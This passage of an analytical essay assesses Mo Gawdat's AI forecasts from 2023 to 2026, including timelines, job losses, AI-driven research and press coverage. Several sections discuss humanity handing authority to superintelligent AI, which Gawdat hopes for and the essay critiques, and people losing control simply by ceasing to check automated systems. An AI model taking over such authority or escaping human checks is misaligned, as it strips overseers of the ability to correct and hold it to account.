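In June 2026 Gawdat added an argument from evolution, that more intelligent beings care about a wider circle of others. People do now care about strangers and animals that their ancestors ignored. But human brains have hardly changed over the centuries this took, so greater intelligence can't be the main cause. Wealth, laws and moral argument are more plausible causes. Humans, the most intelligent species on Earth, also slaughter tens of billions of farm animals a year. Animals evolved a capacity for care because it helped their offspring and their groups survive, and an AI has no such history.

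Gawdat says his view is close to Geoffrey Hinton's idea of an AI with parental care. Hinton's model is a mother and her baby, a rare case in which the less intelligent party gets its way because the more intelligent one cares about it. Hinton wants engineers to build that instinct into AI, though he admits he doesn't know how. Gawdat expects the instinct to come with intelligence, which may explain why Hinton is much more worried. Hinton puts the chance that AI causes human extinction at 10% to 20%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), whereas Gawdat in 2023 put the chance of killer robots hunting people at zero.

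In practice, Gawdat acts more like Hinton, as if intelligence alone won't make AI care about people. He says he is building his relationship service, Emma Love, partly to show AI that people care about love, so that it won't make them hate each other when it is in charge.

Bartlett also asked what would happen if China's AI and America's AI were each told to make their own country prosper. Gawdat said AIs don't see themselves as belonging to a nation. He had Bartlett look up "prosperity" and then said that true prosperity must include everyone on Earth, though the definition Bartlett read out didn't say so. But an AI can follow a government's instructions without seeing itself as belonging to that country. Gawdat also predicted "one brain" without explaining how it would come about. Either the AIs would have to agree to change their goals or one would have to defeat the rest, and he had said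 earlier that he expected several superintelligences to arrive within months of each other.

A single brain would have no rival to correct its mistakes. Bartlett was won over by the idea of one AI told to make everyone healthy and happy, "as long as that directive was clear", but he added that there are always unintended consequences. Gawdat turned to the problem of persuading dictators and trillionaires to give up power. He had said earlier that the world's main problem was that nobody could hold its leaders to account, but a superintelligence would be even harder to hold to account.

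### The argument among AI leaders in November 2026

By late 2026 the heads of the largest AI companies were arguing in public about a version of the handover. Mills reported that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters compare this to driverless cars, saying it makes sense for people to drive less once statistics show that the cars are safer. A lawsuit had also revealed an old Anthropic slide that described a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

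Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people shouldn't accept a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). Amodei said it was "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wanted AI to stay subject to "legitimate democratic processes", and he distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as designing a cancer drug. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that he didn't address his earlier remarks, made in February, that society would want to turn "life-critical" decisions over to AI.

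Gawdat goes further than any of them. Altman and Amodei both say people should stay in charge, while Gawdat hopes they won't. The Anthropic employees come closest to his view, but the driverless-car argument depends on evidence such as crash counts, and nobody has a comparable test for governing a country. In Gawdat's account, fear of a rival would force the handover whether or not the AI had passed such a test.

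Amodei's distinction is a good answer to Gawdat in principle, but the Google servers show how it could fail in practice. The engineers there just stopped checking, though nobody had decided that software should be in charge. Castro also quoted the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who fears that in 5 to 20 years nobody will understand finance, politics or science any more. People could lose control this way without choosing to, and without getting Gawdat's utopia.

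### What he wants people to do

Gawdat's most ambitious proposal is a "CERN of AI", modeled on the physics laboratory near Geneva where many countries share machines that none of them wanted to pay for alone. He would like Abu Dhabi or Saudi Arabia to host the world's AI scientists, who would build AI for everyone. This would end the race if the leading companies and governments joined and gave up their own projects. But AI results are harder to share than those of particle physics because they have much more commercial and military value. The host would also control the computers, and neither Abu Dhabi nor Saudi Arabia is a democracy.

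He wants governments to regulate how people use AI, not how it is designed. He said nobody can design a hammer that drives nails but can't kill, yet the law can punish killing with a hammer. He asked for labels on AI-generated content, limits on surveillance, and a legal right to one's own voice and face. He thought Norway might have introduced such a right, but it was Denmark that had proposed one. He asked investors not to fund any AI they wouldn't want used on their daughter.

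Rules on use suit fraud and fake videos, although fraudsters won't obey a rule to label their fakes. They suit autonomous AI much less well because, unlike a hammer, it can choose its own actions. They also don't cover Gawdat's 2023 complaints about teaching AI to write code and letting agents prompt each other. Those are design decisions, and the harm he feared from them could come before anyone misused the product.

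Gawdat would pay for a better world by spending less on weapons. He put global military spending in 2024 at $2.71 trillion and said that 10% to 12% of it would end extreme poverty. That is about $270 billion to $325 billion a year. Roughly 800 million people live below the World Bank's extreme poverty line of $3 a day, so each would get about a dollar a day. That would lift most of them above the line, because the line is adjusted for local prices and a dollar buys two or three times as much in a poor country as in the United States. His arithmetic therefore works if the money reaches the right people, including those in war zones, and somebody pays it every year.

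His other sums are worse. He said another 10% to 12% would give everyone on the planet free health care, but that comes to less than $40 a person a year, which could at most fill gaps in the poorest countries. He also said fighting climate change would take 100% of the budget, so the budget couldn't cover his whole list. He called moving the money "a simple decision". Bartlett doubted that money was the obstacle, because leaders would still want power and so there would still be war. Gawdat replied that there would be more war.

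**Advice for individuals.** He recommends four skills: learning to use AI, connecting with other people, questioning claims (including his own), and behaving ethically so that AI learns from good examples. The first two are sensible even if all his forecasts are wrong. The fourth is the "good parents" idea from 2023, and it has the same weakness, since companies decide what their models learn from. In 2026 he also advised people to switch AI providers on ethical grounds. That puts pressure on the companies directly, but if competition constrains them as much as he says, it would only work if customers rewarded restraint by more than a company loses by falling behind.

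**National AI.** Gawdat also said in 2026 that countries should build their own AI, and Bartlett pressed him on how this fitted with his warning that the race is the danger. The two are compatible if a country only runs a freely available model on its own computers, which makes it less dependent on foreign companies without advancing the technology. Trying to build the best model in the world would mean joining the race, and each new competitor makes an agreement to slow down harder to reach. But if Gawdat is right that rivals must use the best decision-maker they can get, a government that relies on AI for its defence won't settle for a less capable model.

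AI leaders also disagree about whether safety comes from spreading powerful AI or containing it, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (August 2026). Gawdat recommends both, since national systems would spread it and a CERN of AI would put it all in one place.

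## How have his forecasts changed since 2023, and how do they stand now?

Gawdat has pushed back his deadline for AGI twice since 2023, from 2025 to 2026 and then to the end of 2027. Over the same period, he has moved his date for the end of the hard years earlier, from the 2040s to about 2038.

| Subject | When he spoke | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AGI | May 2023 (Edinburgh) | A machine smarter than humans "by 2025 at the latest" |
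| | August 2025 | "Now I believe 2026, latest"; later, "I've always said AGI is 25-26" |
| | June 2026 | By the end of 2027 at the latest, though for him it has already happened |
| Superintelligence | June 2023 | "A billion times smarter than us by 2045" |
| | August 2025 | "The minute you pass AGI, you're super intelligent" |
| | June 2026 | He rejects the date put to him |
| Jobs | June 2023 | "Mass job losses": "It may take a year. It may take seven" |
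| | August 2025 | "10, 20, 30, 40, 50%" of people in some occupations, with no date |
| | June 2026 | 30% in certain sectors by 2028 |
| Robots | August 2025 | "Four to five years" until they can replace manual workers, then "a long cycle" to build enough of them |
| First trillionaire | August 2025 | "Before 2030" |
| Start of the dystopia | June 2023 | "We're talking 2025, 2026" (for the upheaval in general) |
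| | August 2025 | "Signs in 26", then "a clear slip in 27" |
| | June 2026 | It is "upon us" |
| End of the dystopia | June 2023 | Machines improve things "in the 2040s" |
| | August 2025 | After "12 to 15 years" |
| | June 2026 | About 2038 |
| Can people avoid it? | June 2023 | "We can affect that scenario" |
| | August 2025 | "There's no escaping that" |
| | June 2026 | It "does not necessarily need to happen" |

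### The date for AGI

In August 2025 Gawdat gave two incompatible accounts of his earlier AGI predictions. He first told Bartlett that in 2023 he had forecast AGI for 2027 and now expected it sooner. Later in the interview he said he had always expected it in 2025 or 2026. The 2023 episode of The Diary Of A CEO contains no date for AGI, and the Edinburgh speech from the previous month fits the second account better. AI is arriving faster than he expected according to the first account, but more slowly according to the dates in the table.

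He has also defined AGI in a way that makes his prediction hard to disprove. "My AGI has already happened," he said in 2025, because AI could do everything he could, and do it better. If AGI means AI that outperforms Gawdat, only he can say whether it has arrived. He didn't apply this test consistently. In the same interview he asked how many more years he would be able to write a book "smarter than AI", which implies that he still could.

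By September 2026 he had largely lost interest in the question. According to the Greek site Techblog (2026), he told a conference in Barcelona that talk of AGI mainly helps companies such as OpenAI justify their valuations while they raise money for infrastructure. He said most uses require only a machine better than the average colleague, which already exists. He thought the biggest mistake a business could make was to wait for AGI. His advice is sensible whether AGI comes in 2027 or 2035.

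Gawdat now predicts superintelligence sooner, mainly because he has lowered his threshold for it. In 2023 he was predicting machines a billion times smarter than people. In 2025 he said that if the smartest human has an IQ of 200, an AI with an IQ of 250 would count, so superintelligence would follow AGI almost at once. In the June 2026 episode, one of six envelopes containing predictions gave a date for superintelligence, but Gawdat rejected that date on air, so it isn't one of his forecasts.

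Some professional forecasters have been moving the other way. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, sharply shortened its timelines. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* reports a unanimous view that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. It puts the chance of AI beating top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35% to 65%. Gawdat's current date therefore looks much less eccentric than his earlier ones did. But he says "at the latest", and even these forecasters think there is a good chance that it will take longer.

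### When the dystopia starts and ends

In the August 2025 episode of The Diary Of A CEO, Gawdat gave several starting points for the dystopia he predicted. He said that it had "already started", that there had been signs in 2024 and would be more in 2026, and that the slope would begin in 2027. These can all describe one gradual decline, but then almost any bad news from 2024 onwards could be counted as confirming the forecast.

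The twelve to fifteen years would end between 2037 and 2040 if counted from August 2025, or between 2039 and 2042 if counted from 2027. His 2026 date of about 2038 fits the first range and is close to 2037, the year in which he set the island scene from *Scary Smart* when he spoke to Bartlett in 2023.

In 2023 Gawdat expected things to improve only in the 2040s, so his end date for the dystopia has moved earlier while his deadline for AGI has moved later. This is a little suspicious, because the dystopia is supposed to end at the handover, which depends on AI deciding better than leaders do. A later AGI should therefore mean a later end, unless something else speeds up the handover. He doesn't seem to have worked out one date from the other.

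In both the 2025 and 2026 episodes, Gawdat thinks that people could prevent the dystopia, but he doesn't expect them to. In 2023 he also thought they could, and he was more hopeful that they would try. In 2025 he said there was no escaping it, but minutes later he said it was "completely within our hands" to change how people use AI, though he didn't think humanity was aware enough to do so. Near the end of that episode he said utopia could come in 10 to 15 years "or immediately", if people kept their worst impulses in check. In 2026 he said again, with qualifications, that people could avoid the dystopia.

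### What has happened so far

Gawdat's general direction looks right for young people in office work. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (August 2026), the Stanford researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Their finding of no widespread displacement counts against Gawdat as much as the employment gap supports him. The 19% is a gap between groups, which can open up because firms hire fewer beginners, so it doesn't mean that 19% of these young people lost a job.

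Call centres are a better test, because Gawdat has used them as an example since 2025. Revelio Labs, a workforce data firm, reported in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026) that global call-centre employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The fall began in rich countries and coincided with the rise of AI chatbots. In the middle-income countries Revelio studied, half of the workers who left found other jobs in customer service, sales or offices, usually for less pay.

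In 2025, Gawdat imagined a call centre losing 10% of its agents, which was the right order of magnitude. His description of the present was much less accurate. In the same interview, he listed paralegals, financial researchers, analysts, graphic designers and call centre agents, and said it looked as if "half of those jobs are being replaced already". Even a year later, far fewer than half of all call centre jobs had gone.

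Gawdat has since become more cautious himself. In Barcelona, according to Techblog, he said that jobs weren't disappearing in the way the headlines claimed. He said AI had so far mainly replaced call centre workers, and that several companies that tried it had lost money and customers and brought people back. He said the hype was ahead of everyday experience because people who work in AI see its abilities about a year before everyone else, which is how long it takes to build products that others can use easily. That may explain some of the delay, but not why companies that had already installed the technology went back to employing people.

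His forecast of 30% in certain sectors by 2028 isn't due yet. It will also be hard to score, because "certain sectors" lets him choose the ones that shrink most.

In 2025, Gawdat was more concerned about AI that improves AI than about AGI, and he said nobody was talking about it. He asked Bartlett to imagine hiring the best engineer in the world to build the next AI. Once AI was better than that engineer, a company would use the AI instead. If one company did this, he said, every rival would copy it.

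Gawdat gave the example of AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which AI models propose changes to computer code, programs test them and the best versions go into another round. He thought it had improved Google's AI infrastructure by about 8%, though he asked Bartlett not to quote him on the number. Google gave a much smaller figure when it announced the system in May 2025. It said that AlphaEvolve's scheduling method recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources worldwide, which is still a great deal of computing at Google's scale.

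Events since then support him strongly. In September 2026, Anthropic estimated in a post on measuring the pace of AI development that its model Claude, under human supervision, had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so the exact share is uncertain, but OpenAI has reported a similar trend. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), it estimated that its agents completed without help 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

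An AI can speed up research by running experiments, but the intelligence explosion that Gawdat expects to follow also requires it to come up with better ideas. Epoch AI, a research group, tested this in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) by asking two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method. So Gawdat was right that companies would use AI to build AI and that rivals would do the same, but the process hasn't yet reached the point where people no longer matter to it.

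**Discoveries.** In 2023 Gawdat said that ChatGPT only recombined what people had written, but that "very soon they'll come up with things we've never found out". In 2025 Bartlett read him an essay by Sam Altman predicting that systems able to "figure out new insights" would probably arrive in 2026, and Gawdat agreed with nearly all of it. The prediction of new discoveries is his clearest success. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that in November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic released a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers open since 1859.

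Gawdat's short-term forecasts from 2023 did badly. He expected furlough schemes for workers displaced by AI within a year, and none appeared. He said GPT-5 could be a few months away, but OpenAI released it in August 2025, 26 months after the interview. The Edinburgh deadline for a machine smarter than humans passed at the end of 2025. His next deadline, 2026 "latest" for AGI, runs out this month. He will miss that too if AGI means AI that is better than people at everything, since OpenAI's agents still fail at more than half of the short research tasks in the company's own study.

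Gawdat's prediction of the **first trillionaire** has until the end of 2029 to come true. The sum is plausible, since Elon Musk was worth about half a trillion dollars in late 2025. But Gawdat predicted "a new Elon Musk or Larry Ellison" who would get there "because of AI investments". If Musk himself passed a trillion, people could argue about whether he counted as new and how much of the money came from AI rather than cars and rockets. Gawdat also said there were probably many trillionaires already whom nobody knew about, which would mean the first had already appeared.

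Some of Gawdat's predictions are too vague to score. In Barcelona he predicted that the world would be unrecognisable by the end of 2027, which nobody can check because a mathematician may already feel that way about the world while a plumber notices little difference. Nor can anyone check the 4,000 IQ points that he said in 2025 people would borrow from AI within three years, or the boost of 400 points advertised in the notes to the June 2026 episode of The Diary Of A CEO. In Barcelona he also expected an "agentic explosion" within a year at most, led by teams of 20 or 1,000 AI agents working on one problem for days or weeks. That prediction is easier to test, because anyone can check whether companies use such teams.

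### Headlines and reactions

The best-known line from the 2025 episode, that the next 15 years "will be hell before we get to heaven", comes from the episode's title. Business Today's *'Next 15 years will be hell...'* (2025) quoted Gawdat as saying it, but he never does in the interview. He said he believed those years would be okay for some people and "very tough for others", such as those who lose their jobs or live under attack from autonomous weapons.

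Business Today changed other details too. It reported Gawdat as saying that anyone outside the top 0.1% is a peasant, but the figure in the transcript is 1%. It also changed his 350 developers to 300 people and credited him with a warning of "a lot of social unrest". In the transcript, Gawdat asks what would happen in America if unemployment reached 30%, and Bartlett answers that there would be social unrest.

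Burleigh (2025) based the headline of her Fortune report, *AI is gutting workforces*, on Gawdat's remark that chief executives are "celebrating" their savings without seeing that AI will replace them as well. Gawdat clearly agreed with this, but he was repeating a joke he credited to the physicist Max Tegmark. Burleigh also wrote of a "jobs armageddon" within 5 to 15 years, but the phrase is hers, and Gawdat gave no such range for job losses.

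The strongest prediction in 2026 came from the show itself. According to the notes to the June episode, 30% of jobs "will disappear by 2027". Gawdat had predicted a 30% loss only in certain sectors, by 2028. If those sectors employed a fifth of all workers, for example, he was predicting a loss of 6% of all jobs. The title, *Tech Whistleblower: You Only Have 3 Years Left Before This Hits!*, also fits Gawdat poorly, since he said that the dystopia was already here and had left Google eight years earlier.

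A day later the interview appeared in a database of AI incidents and hazards run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The entry, OECD's *Ex-Google X Executive Warns of Imminent Global Disruption from AI* (2026), is an AI-generated summary and doesn't represent the organisation's views. It includes Gawdat's claim that AGI might arrive by 2027, whereas the show's own notes include his claim that it is already here.

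Press coverage of the 2025 episode was mostly sympathetic. Burleigh mentioned Gawdat's forecast alongside those of Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Business Today mentioned it alongside Geoffrey Hinton's warnings. Neither quoted an economist or anyone else who disagreed with him. Altman and Hassabis's agreement is weaker support than it looks, because both run companies that benefit when investors expect AGI soon. Gawdat himself made much the same point about Altman.

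Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, makes a more general case against trusting such predictions. Véliz (2026), in *The Future Doesn't Get Predicted — It Gets Produced*, suggests asking who is making a prediction, what they gain if people believe it, and whether the number comes from data or "out of thin air". Gawdat does have something to sell, since his book *Alive* was due in October 2026, the same month as the launch of Emma Love, which he said was already worth $100 million. He has less to gain than an executive about to take an AI company public, the case Véliz had in mind. Her question about data raises a bigger problem, because Gawdat has never shown how he arrived at "exactly" 12 to 15 years.

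In an interview for The Maybe's podcast *Beware the AI Prophets*, Véliz went further and called a prediction "a command disguised as a description". If managers believe that AI will soon do a job, they stop hiring for it, and the forecast comes true because they believed it. Something like this may already be happening. Burleigh reported that companies including Duolingo and Klarna had cut staff or stopped hiring to prepare for AI. Gawdat described call centres in Barcelona that replaced their staff and then had to bring people back. They may have acted on a forecast before the technology was good enough.

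The criticism fits his forecasts about jobs better than those about war and surveillance, which he makes in the hope that governments will prove him wrong. Véliz would rather people prepared for several possible futures than relied on one prediction. Gawdat suggested something similar in 2025, when he wanted labour ministries to plan for the possibility that driverless cars would replace California's taxi and Uber drivers. He also told Bartlett that anyone who claims to be able to predict the future is "arrogant", although he had said "I can guarantee you" about the first trillionaire earlier in the same interview.
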